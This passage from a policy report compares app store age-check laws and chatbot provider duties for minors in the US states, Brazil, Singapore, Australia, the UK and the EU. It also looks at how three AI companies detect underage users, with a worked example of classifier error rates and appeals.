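The main difficulty with the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is that selling a book is also a commercial transaction, yet a state can't escape strict scrutiny just by regulating the sale. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, even though parents could still buy the games for them. The Fifth Circuit's order doesn't discuss that case. It relies partly on a 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites. Those sites carry material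 that states may lawfully keep from children, but most apps don't carry such material.

The act also leaves a gap for contracts, because Elena can accept a chatbot's terms on its website without a parent's approval, and the website can collect the same data. The Fifth Circuit answered that a state need not deal with a whole problem at once. That is sound law under intermediate scrutiny, but the gap makes the act less useful for chatbots that people mostly use on the web.

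The two courts disagreed on several narrower points:

- Pitman thought that the exceptions for emergency and testing apps made the whole act depend on content. The Fifth Circuit said they apply only to parental consent, and that a court could strike out the testing exception alone.
- Pitman found the rules on ratings and significant changes too vague. The Fifth Circuit found them clear enough, partly because developers can follow industry standards.
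- Pitman barred Texas from enforcing the act against anyone. The Fifth Circuit said any injunction should protect only the plaintiffs and identified members of CCIA.

The third point may matter less than it seems. Apple and Google are both CCIA members, so even a narrow injunction could free the two main app stores from checking ages. Developers outside CCIA would still have to use the age categories, but the stores might no longer supply them.

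The Fifth Circuit mentions chatbots once, in a footnote that quotes a brief from two child-safety groups. The brief says that children have been "encouraged toward self-harm by chatbots", often in apps that stores present as safe for young teenagers. That claim supports the state's aim more than its method, because a parent who sees a misleading rating on the consent screen is likely to approve the download, and the act accepts ratings that developers work out in good faith.

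The order is a prediction about the appeal. Two of the three judges signed the reasoning, and the third, Catharina Haynes, agreed only to suspend the injunction. Because the plaintiffs want the courts to strike down the whole act, they must show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its lawful ones. They can cite its effect on apps like the offline dictionary, but Texas can cite subscription companion apps as a lawful use.

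### The Utah and Alabama suits

CCIA also sued Utah, but it dropped the case on 21 April 2026, after the legislature had postponed the duties and removed the attorney general's power to enforce the act. That second change makes the law harder to challenge. Companies usually contest a statute in advance by asking a judge to stop a state official from enforcing it, and no Utah official now has that power. The law firm McDermott warns in *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* that companies may have to wait until a family sues one of them. Texas used a similar design for its 2021 abortion law.

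Utah's lawmakers also changed the parts of the act that resembled those Pitman had criticized. They deleted the exception for emergency apps and stated that nobody has to create a rating system. Removing the exception may strengthen Utah's claim that its law applies regardless of content. But from May 2027 a Utah teenager will apparently need a parent's consent to download a crisis hotline's app, and a teenager in trouble at home may be unwilling to ask. The Utah Legislature's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025) would have allowed the download without consent.

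Alabama's law could bring the next ruling. The state enacted it on 17 February 2026, and it allows the attorney general to enforce it and parents to sue (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2026). In a complaint filed in federal court in Montgomery, CCIA argues that the law "walls off virtually all mobile apps behind a series of verification and consent gates". The group's president, Matt Schruers, says that all internet users would need to show government ID (Jones, *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama’s App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment*, 2026). That claim is overstated if Alabama's law works as Everett describes, because stores may use any commercially available method or follow rules that the attorney general is still writing.

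Those rules will probably arrive after the law takes effect. Steve Marshall, the attorney general, has asked parents and companies how to judge age-verification methods, how long stores should keep the data and how to stop minors from getting round the checks. They have until 8 January 2027 to reply, a week after the duties begin. Alabama is in a different federal appeals circuit from Texas, so its judges don't have to follow the Fifth Circuit. If the two circuits disagree, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take up the question.

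### The bills in Congress

Senator Lee's federal App Store Accountability Act would apply the same basic model nationwide. Representative John James of Michigan introduced the House version. The bill was still awaiting passage in September 2026, when Paul Burch, a sheriff in Alabama, urged Congress to act (Burch, 2026). Alabama had already passed its own law.

The Parents Over Platforms Act, a rival House bill from Jake Auchincloss and Erin Houchin, would rely more on ages that users declare and leave more responsibility with the apps. It is closer to California's law than to Texas's.

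The effect of a federal law on chatbot providers would depend largely on preemption, its power to override state laws. If Congress replaced every state law, a provider could use one definition of a significant change and one rule for conflicting ages, but families in Utah and Alabama might lose their right to sue. If Congress set only a minimum, states could keep stricter rules, and providers would have to follow both federal and state law.

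A federal clause that overrode any state law "relating to" age checks might also override laws that make chatbot providers check ages themselves, though a clause limited to the duties of app stores would be much less likely to.

A federal act would face the same First Amendment dispute, because the amendment restricts Congress as well as the states. If the Supreme Court accepted the bookshop comparison, a federal version of the Texas act would probably be unconstitutional too.

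## Store duties outside the United States

The American acts depend mainly on a parent's consent to each download. Governments elsewhere have mostly given stores the simpler job of keeping minors away from apps rated for adults. According to MacRumors' *Apple Now Blocks 18+ App Downloads in Australia, Brazil, and Singapore* (2026), Apple has blocked these downloads in all three countries since 24 February 2026 until it confirms that the user is an adult.

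The block stops a 15-year-old in Sydney from installing the hypothetical romantic companion, which Apple rates 18+, but not the general assistant, which it rates 16+. The laws behind the block differ considerably, and Brazil's requires the most of the stores.

### Brazil

Brazil's Digital Statute for Children and Adolescents, known as ECA Digital, took effect on 17 March 2026. Article 12 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025) requires app stores and operating systems to check users' ages, let parents supervise children's access to apps, and offer apps an age signal through an API. A minor's download needs a parent's free and informed consent, and the store can't treat a parent's silence as consent.

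A decree issued the next day, Government of Brazil's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026), fills in the details. Stores and operating systems must:

- ask for an age or age range when someone opens an account, then check it by a reliable method
- supply the age signal free of charge, without the user's birth date or identity
- show parents the app's rating before asking for their approval
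- let users challenge a wrong age, and give reasons for the decision
- act against people who open several accounts to get round the checks

This resembles the Texas system, but Brazil qualifies parental consent with "progressive autonomy", the principle that children should decide more for themselves as they grow up. Neither text gives an age at which a teenager can download an app alone, so it is unclear how much say a 17-year-old has. Brazil's rule on conflicting ages is simpler than the American ones. If the result of the provider's own check differs from the store's signal, the provider must apply whichever protects the child more.

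These duties cover chatbots because they cover apps in general. The decree also mentions language models and conversational agents by name, but in an article addressed to providers. It treats sexually explicit or erotic exchanges with an AI as pornography, so the provider must verify ages itself and cannot rely on the store's check alone.

Providers that people reach through a browser must also check ages if they offer material unsuitable for minors, and they may use an age signal from the store or operating system. That could close part of the web gap, but it fits poorly with Google's terms, which let only the app that requested a signal use it.

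On the App Store in Brazil, a chatbot with romantic features is rated A18. The "A" marks a rating calculated from the developer's answers, and Apple uses different symbols for official ratings from the Ministry of Justice and Public Security. The decree directs the ministry to consider factors beyond content, including compulsive use, manipulative design and effects on children's health. Ricardo Lewandowski, as justice minister, said that ratings would also consider potentially dangerous interactions with AI agents, Itabira Online reports. A friendly companion chatbot that gives advice on sleep could be rated A10 under Apple's formula, but the ministry could in principle rate it higher if it encourages children to use it compulsively.

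The regulator, the National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), says in *Eca Digital (English)* (2026) that it is starting with the stores because a few companies dominate the market, so action against them affects many services at once. It told Apple, Google and Microsoft to submit documents by July on how their age checks work and what data they use. It is due to begin enforcing the age-check duties in January 2027 but can act sooner on serious breaches.

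Penalties range from a warning, with up to 30 days to fix the problem, to a fine of up to 10 percent of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil. Only a court can suspend or ban a service. If the company doesn't comply, the blocking order goes to telecoms companies and others that connect users to servers, so it would affect a chatbot's website as well as its app.

### Singapore

Singapore regulates the app stores of Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung, which its media regulator, IMDA, lists in *Designated App Distribution Services*. According to *Singapore reins in app stores to protect the young* (Chia and Koh, 2025), a code of practice has applied to these stores since 31 March 2025, but they had another year to introduce age checks.

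Since 1 April 2026 the stores have had to stop under-18s from downloading unsuitable apps. IMDA's *Keeping Young Users Safe Online* lists document checks, estimates from a face or voice, and inferences from account history as acceptable ways of checking age. A store may run the check when someone logs in or when they try to download an 18+ app.

The age-check rule's weak point is that stores decide which apps are unsuitable through their own ratings. If two stores rate the same companion app differently, one may block a 16-year-old while the other allows access, and both would apparently comply with the rule.

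The code's other duties don't depend on ratings. Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations under code of practice for online safety for app distribution services* says stores must review apps before release and have powers to act against providers that don't comply. The law firm Rahmat Lim's *New Code of Practice for Online Safety for App Distribution Services* lists the six kinds of harmful content the code covers, including sexual content, suicide and self-harm, and content that endangers public health. None of the six is specific to AI, and emotional dependence isn't among them, but a chatbot that encouraged a user to stop eating would seem to fall within the list.

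The regulator can also direct a store to disable access to "egregious content" for users in Singapore, according to Baker McKenzie's *New Online Safety Code of Practice for App Distribution Services*.

### Australia

Australia has the most detailed rules on what a store must do about a doubtful rating. Industry groups wrote them, and eSafety, the online safety regulator, registered them as a binding code. The code took effect on 9 March 2026, but stores had until 9 September to check ages for adult apps, according to eSafety's *Frequently asked questions about access to online porn and other adult content*. Apple started these checks more than six months before the deadline.

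eSafety's *Schedule 7* (2025), the code for app stores, defines an adult app as one rated only for people aged 18 and over. A store must check age before letting anyone download such an app, unless this isn't feasible or a written risk assessment finds that children are unlikely to get adult apps from that store. If either exception applies, the store must take some other suitable action.

Stores must also have a procedure for reviewing whether the rating a developer gives an app is appropriate. If the rating looks wrong, the store must ask the developer to reconsider and, if the answer isn't satisfactory, take action, which may include delisting the app. The code suggests reviewing the rating again when the developer updates the app or when many users object to the rating. Stores must accept user feedback about ratings, but they don't have to reply to it or change a rating because one person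 complained.

For chatbots this duty has large gaps:

- It concerns pornography, self-harm material and simulated gambling. A store needn't ask whether a companion encourages dependence or an assistant gives bad medical advice.
- It requires a procedure, not a correct rating.
- A store must review apps only as far as is "reasonably practicable", and the code accepts that it can't see content an app fetches after installation. Almost everything a chatbot writes arrives that way.
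- It excludes the store owner's own apps. Gemini is therefore outside the code on Google Play but inside it on Apple's store, although Google has separate duties as the chatbot's provider.

The store code doesn't mention chatbots, but eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) notes that the wider set of codes covers AI-generated material and companion chatbots. If an app exists mainly to provide pornography or self-harm material, the store's agreement must oblige the developer to carry out any age checks that another code requires. If the developer doesn't, a store that relied on one of the exceptions must remove the app after a reasonable time, but a store that checks ages itself doesn't have to.

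It is too early to judge how carefully stores examine ratings. eSafety cannot demand a compliance report before March 2027. Meanwhile, the age checks rely on ratings with known errors. Information Age's *Apple begins App Store age checks in Australia* points out that Apple's block will miss games with the wrong rating until someone corrects it, and the same must be true of an AI girlfriend app rated 4+.

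eSafety has also considered using the stores against chatbot providers that ignore the law. A week before the March deadline, Reuters examined 50 popular text-based AI products and found no apparent steps towards compliance at 30 of them. The regulator responded that it would use all its powers, including against "gatekeeper services such as search engines and app stores", according to Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026). It didn't say which power it had in mind. Australia's Online Safety Act lets it order a store to stop offering an app that helps people post the worst illegal material, such as child abuse images. A chatbot that merely lacks an age check wouldn't obviously qualify.

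Under Australia's app store code, age signals are voluntary. In an announcement, eSafety urged social media platforms to accept them and warned that refusing would raise "serious questions" about their commitment. It did not make the same request of chatbot providers in that announcement.

### The United Kingdom

British law doesn't yet require app stores to check users' ages or correct apps' ratings. The Online Safety Act requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to report on stores' role in children's exposure to harmful content and on whether more age checks by stores would help. Ministers can then impose duties on stores by regulation, without a new act of Parliament.

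Ofcom's report on app stores doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Ofcom collected evidence for it from 3 November to 1 December 2025 through its *Call for evidence* (2025), which also covered a separate report on age assurance. MLex's *Age checks, app store safeguards under scrutiny* (2025) gave 2026 and 2027 as the years for the two reports. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), published in July, is about how websites and apps check ages, so it doesn't fulfil the duty to report on stores.

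The new report may not cover every chatbot. It looks at apps regulated by the act, which was drafted around search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. A companion chatbot that talks to one person and never searches the web is hard to place in any of those groups.

Ofcom can already ask a court for an access restriction order if a regulated service breaks its duties and other measures fail. The order can require an app store to stop offering the service's app.

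### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security with "appropriate and proportionate" measures. The European Commission lists the App Store and Google Play as very large platforms, so since August 2023 they have also had to assess and reduce the serious risks their services pose, including risks to children. A breach can bring a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

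The DSA doesn't specify how stores must do this. It sets no age below which a store must block a download, and it says platforms need not collect extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. The duties apply to how stores handle all apps, including chatbots, but don't mention chatbots specifically.

In October 2025 the European Commission asked Apple and Google how they apply age ratings and how they prevent people, including minors, from downloading illegal or harmful apps. It gave gambling apps and nudify tools as examples. The companies have to answer, but the request is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

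Small companies are exempt from the DSA's general duty to protect minors. The exemption could matter for alternative marketplaces, where Apple's ban on pornography doesn't apply either. Other national or EU rules might still restrict sexually explicit companion chatbots.

The AI Act has banned nudify apps since 2 December 2026. The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so it binds the company that makes or supplies the nudify tool and the people who use it, but not a store merely because it lists the app. "Placing on the market" means supplying a system for the first time, which the developer does. Listing the app would therefore not breach the ban even if the store counted as a "distributor", which the act defines as a company in the supply chain that makes a system available. Apple and Google would be bound directly if they supplied such a tool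 themselves.

The ban still affects the stores indirectly. An app that is illegal under the AI Act is also likely to count as illegal content under the DSA. Anyone can report it to the store, and a store that knows about it and does nothing may lose its protection from liability for what others distribute there. A campaign group that finds a nudify app in a German search result can now cite a law instead of arguing about Apple's guidelines.

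The ban also applies however users get the app, so it covers apps from alternative marketplaces, where Apple's own rule against intimate deepfakes of adults seems not to apply.

### Chatbots that governments got removed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had one of the world's most downloaded apps in January 2025. Within weeks, several governments acted against its chatbot, mainly because of how it handled personal data.

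Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on 28 January what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The authority didn't order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data until 30 January, after the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The order was not addressed to the stores. Copies already on phones still worked at first.

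In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads on 15 February after the privacy regulator advised it to. The regulator later found that the company had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, abroad without proper consent. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

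In May, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The stores then had to examine her complaint and reach a decision, but they did not have to agree with her. Neither company is known to have removed the app in response.

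Shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, Apple removed many chatbot apps from its Chinese store. It told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and that such services needed a government licence. The same apps stayed available in other countries.

None of these cases was chiefly about children. Talkie's removal was, but no government is known to have ordered it.

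### Age checks, accurate ratings and removal on order

| | Age checks at the store | Accurate ratings | Removal on order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Required since March 2026, with parental consent | The ministry can replace a calculated rating | Courts can suspend or ban a service |
| Singapore | Required since April 2026 for 18+ apps | The age block relies on the stores' own ratings | The regulator can direct a store to disable access |
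| Australia | Required since September 2026 for adult apps | Stores must consider and reconsider developers' ratings | Possible for apps that spread the worst illegal material |
| United Kingdom | No duty yet | No duty yet | A court can order a store to stop offering a regulated service |
| European Union | No explicit duty | The Commission has questioned Apple and Google | Authorities can order action against illegal content |

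Age checks work when a developer declares that its chatbot is for adults. They don't keep children from using a companion chatbot whose developer has secured an undeserved 9+ rating, or a copy that is already installed. Parents in Australia were among those who complained about Talkie. Apple rated the app 18+, and minors in Australia have been unable to download it from the App Store since February. These parents' children may have installed it earlier, or used Google Play, the website or a parent's account.

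Rating duties target developers who give wrong answers about their apps. Australia's duties are the most specific, but they cover only a few kinds of content and require a store to judge a product it can inspect very little of. Brazil's broader criteria suit companion chatbots better, if the ministry has enough staff to examine the chatbots.

Removing an app from the store doesn't depend on an honest rating or a correct age, so it is the only one of these tools that works against a provider that refuses to cooperate with anyone. But it also takes the app away from adults who use it harmlessly, and a government can normally demand removal only in its own country.

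## Laws that put the duty on the chatbot provider

An app store's role mostly ends once the app is installed. If a user tells a chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, only the company that runs the chatbot can control its reply. Laws on chatbot providers regulate that conversation, and they apply equally to chatbots on websites.

*Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 American states with laws that put the duty on the chatbot provider in June 2026, and Hawaii joined them by July. California and New York were among the first, and both have since passed stricter laws that apply from January 2027.

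### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Because this definition depends on what the chatbot can do rather than how its provider markets it, a general assistant with a memory probably qualifies. CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot the law covers. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, and video game characters that can only discuss the game.

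Some of the duties protect every user. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the provider must clearly disclose that it is artificial. The provider must also warn users, in the app and on the website, that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

The most important duty is the crisis protocol, which neither store requires. To let its chatbot talk to anyone, a provider must maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal or self-harm content. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the provider must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The provider must also publish details of the protocol. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that detecting suicidal thoughts may require a provider to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information, which would reduce users' privacy.

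Three more duties apply only when the provider knows that the user is a minor:

- It must tell the minor that they are talking to an AI, even if nobody could mistake it for a person.
- At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

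A typical user might never see the three-hour reminder, since American visitors to Character.AI's website averaged about 25 minutes a day in early 2026. The sexual content rule is also narrow. It doesn't seem to cover written erotic role-play with a 15-year-old if the chatbot produces no images and doesn't urge the child to do anything. Apple's guidelines are stricter because they ban explicit text.

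From July 2027, providers must report each year how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. The count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the provider's detector is sensitive.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

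A provider that never asks users' ages can say it doesn't know who is a minor, as it can under the American children's privacy act, and it would then owe the three extra duties to almost nobody. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry lobbying, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Newsom had declined to sign a stricter bill that Steyer's side preferred.

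### Adam's Law

Much of that stricter bill returned a year later as SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Padilla's office.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so it can no longer avoid the duties by not asking about age. To determine age, the provider normally uses the unverified signal from California's Digital Age Assurance Act. A teenager who lied about their age when setting up the phone may therefore still get the adult version.

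From July 2027, a provider that admits minors must set these defaults for them, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions from age 16
- no push notifications
- no more than one hour in a single session
- no more than two hours a day in total

Teenagers with no linked parent account cannot change the default settings. Adults cannot change them either if their provider chooses to treat everyone as a child, unless the provider actually knows they are adults.

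The provider must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or suggesting that the child come back often. Of these, only romance appears in Apple's rating questionnaire. If the provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, if that wouldn't endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

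Adam's Law also covers model changes, which store review can easily miss. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the provider must assess the risks to children, document how it tested for them and reduce those it finds. A modification counts as substantial if it materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, even if the app on the phone stays the same. Independent audits become mandatory in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably covers most companies that make only companion chatbots.

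Providers that bar children avoid most of this. They still have to check ages and publish a description of how they do so.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue too, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law may leave a gap that legislators are very unlikely to have intended. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so they presumably end on 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. Most of the replacement duties start on 1 July 2027. Read literally, the law requires no break reminders for minors between those dates, though the suicide protocol remains.

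### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025 and applies to users of all ages. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires AI companion providers to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to a crisis service. Providers must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (required no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but that users can't sue.

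Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which applies from 1 January. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that a provider must keep from minors. Several of them would change how an ordinary chatbot talks:

- suggesting that it is human, alive or has emotions
- implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
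- presenting outputs as its personal opinions
- flattery
- asking about the user's feelings unprompted
- using health or personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier

The list also includes sexually explicit material, encouragement of self-harm and advice to keep conversations secret.

New York's law covers a friendly companion app that gives sleep advice, an app that Apple's questionnaire could rate 9+. It also covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, unless the system's only purpose is something like customer service or research assistance and it can't respond on other topics. The homework helper might need that exemption, because telling a child "I'm your tutor" could imply a position of authority. Under the law, a 16-year-old who told the general assistant about a nut allergy on Monday would have to mention it again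 on Tuesday before asking for a recipe.

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, finds the line between ordinary responsiveness and banned behaviour unclear. The state's Business Council argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That seems exaggerated for a homework app, but a provider facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may well decide that teenage users aren't worth the risk. California's "reasonable measures" standard gives a provider more protection when its model occasionally produces a prohibited response.

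In New York, the 12 features must also stay off for every user until the provider has determined, by a permitted method, that the person isn't a minor. Providers can rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are under 18, so the self-declared adult signal that may be enough in California doesn't meet this requirement. Providers must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider.

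### Other states and Congress

Oregon's and Washington's laws also take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Oregon requires providers to stop chatbots from simulating romance or emotional dependence with minors. It also lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Idaho's and Nebraska's laws take effect in July 2027. Inside Privacy's *State and federal developments in minors privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia, Connecticut and Colorado will require parental tools for users under 18.

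The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in October 2025. According to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), the bill would ban AI companions for minors, make every chatbot disclose that it isn't human or a licensed professional, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it.

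Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the bill would require all chatbots to verify users' ages. Adults would therefore have to prove their age to use even a homework helper. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that civil liberties groups and privacy advocates consider the bill's language too broad. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes both age verification and blanket bans, and instead recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include technology companies.

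In June, the House passed a package called the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117. It includes some chatbot restrictions, but *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it omits the general duty of care that senators consider essential. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff have introduced a separate chatbot bill, the SAFE KIDS Act.

### Australia's codes

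The set of industry codes that governs Australia's app stores has also covered companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, a provider must either stop the chatbot from generating sexually explicit and similar material for anyone or use appropriate age assurance to keep children away from it. The provider must also offer crisis and mental health information.

In drafts of the codes, the companion rules didn't cover chatbots inside messaging and social media services. eSafety asked the industry to strengthen the rules before it registered the codes. The gap mattered for chatbots such as Meta AI, which teenagers mostly encounter inside other apps.

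The codes don't prescribe a method of age assurance or require government ID. eSafety says it will pursue systemic failures, not individual cases in which a child gets past the age check. A company that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The codes regulate kinds of material, so a chatbot that makes a child emotionally dependent on it without producing anything sexual or harmful would probably comply.

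### Which protections depend on knowing the user's age

| Law | For every user | For minors | What triggers the protection for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide protocol; AI disclosure if the user could be misled | Break reminders; limits on sexual content | The provider knows the user is a minor |
| California, Adam's Law | Nothing extra, unless the provider treats everyone as a child | Time limits; no romance or emotional manipulation | An age check, usually the device's signal |
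| New York, 2025 law | Suicide protocol; regular AI disclosure | Nothing extra | Not applicable |
| New York, 2026 law | Unsafe features off until an age check | Unsafe features stay off | The default for anyone not shown to be an adult |
| Australia | Crisis information | No sexually explicit or similar material | Age assurance, or a block for everyone |
| GUARD Act (bill) | Disclosure that the chatbot isn't human or a licensed professional | No AI companions | Age verification for everyone |

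Protections that apply to every user still work when the provider gets someone's age wrong. The suicide protocol still covers a 14-year-old who passes for an adult, but the time limits and the ban on romance do not. Providers need a way to identify minors before they can apply the protections meant only for them.

### How three providers look for minors

OpenAI, Character.AI and Anthropic all look for minors among their users, but they treat the ones they find differently.

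OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages in January 2026. It bases the estimate on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. Users who seem to be under 18, and some whose age is uncertain, get a more restricted version. Adults can lift the restrictions by taking a selfie or showing ID.

OpenAI also announced parental controls in September 2025, according to AM 920 The Answer's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and image generation. OpenAI may alert parents if it detects signs that the teenager is in acute distress. However, the teenager has to accept the link and can use a different account.

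Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The ban goes much further than SB 243, which would have let the company keep offering minors these conversations with break reminders. It also makes the age check far more important, since a minor who passes as an adult can still have the conversations the company decided were too risky for minors.

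Anthropic, which bars minors from Claude, looks for conversations in which users say they are under 18, reviews them, and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025 it said it was developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. An adult mistaken for a minor loses the whole account, rather than just some features as on ChatGPT. Anthropic therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence before disabling an account, which means missing more teenagers.

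None of the three appears to have published a full set of error rates. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with OpenAI's system, reported in 2026 that it had at one stage classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. The share of adults wrongly classified as minors is at least as important. Independent tests are also scarce. Common Sense Media's tests of Claude with teenage accounts didn't measure how often Anthropic later catches minors who lied about their age.

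Smaller companies often do less. In March 2026, eSafety reported on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI and found that most relied on users to declare their own age, according to CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*.

### What a fairly good classifier gets wrong

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, 10 percent of them minors. Its classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors and misclassifies 5 percent of the adults as minors. The figures are invented, though the 10 percent miss rate is close to the one reported for OpenAI.

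The classifier catches 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults. That makes 135,000 flagged users, a third of them adults. If only 2 percent of the users were minors, the same classifier would do much worse:

| | 10% of users are minors | 2% of users are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 90,000 | 18,000 |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 | 49,000 |
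| Adults as a share of those flagged | 33% | 73% |

An adults-only app that already keeps most minors out is more like the second column. Nearly three in four of the accounts its classifier flagged would belong to adults, so the app shouldn't delete accounts on that result alone.

With the same model, a stricter classifier catches more minors but also flags more adults. How strict it should be depends on what happens to the people it flags. The provider can reasonably flag many people if a flagged adult only loses romantic role-play until they take a selfie, which is a nuisance, but not if that adult loses years of saved work, which is a real harm.

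### The appeals that follow

With tens of thousands of adults wrongly flagged, the provider needs an appeal process that works without staff reading every case. A reasonable one would go roughly like this:

1. The provider tells the user that it has restricted the account, what has changed and how to appeal. It keeps the user's conversations and lets them export their work.
2. The user chooses between at least two checks, such as a selfie and an ID, and can try the other if one fails.
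3. The restrictions stay in place during the check, but crisis help remains available.
4. A person reviews the case if the automatic checks fail or disagree.
5. The provider records the result, so that the classifier doesn't flag the same adult again the next week, and deletes the selfie or ID.

New York requires providers to delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, with an exception for legal compliance. If a user disputes the result a month later, the provider may have nothing left to review and would then have to repeat the check. Like the Texas law, New York's doesn't specify whether providers must also delete the result itself ("adult" or "minor").

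Minors will appeal too. If all 90,000 correctly flagged minors took the selfie check and it wrongly passed 5 percent of them, another 4,500 would get the adult version, raising the number of minors in it from 10,000 to 14,500. A teenager could also use an older sibling's face or ID, so the provider might reasonably flag an account again if strong new evidence appears after a successful appeal.

### Enforcement so far

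The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce their age limits and make money from engagement. Companies must answer such orders, but an order is not an accusation of breaking the law. The agency doesn't appear to have published findings from the inquiry.

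In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told OpenAI that he had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. The company had already ended open-ended chat for minors, but better safeguards don't remove liability for earlier conduct.

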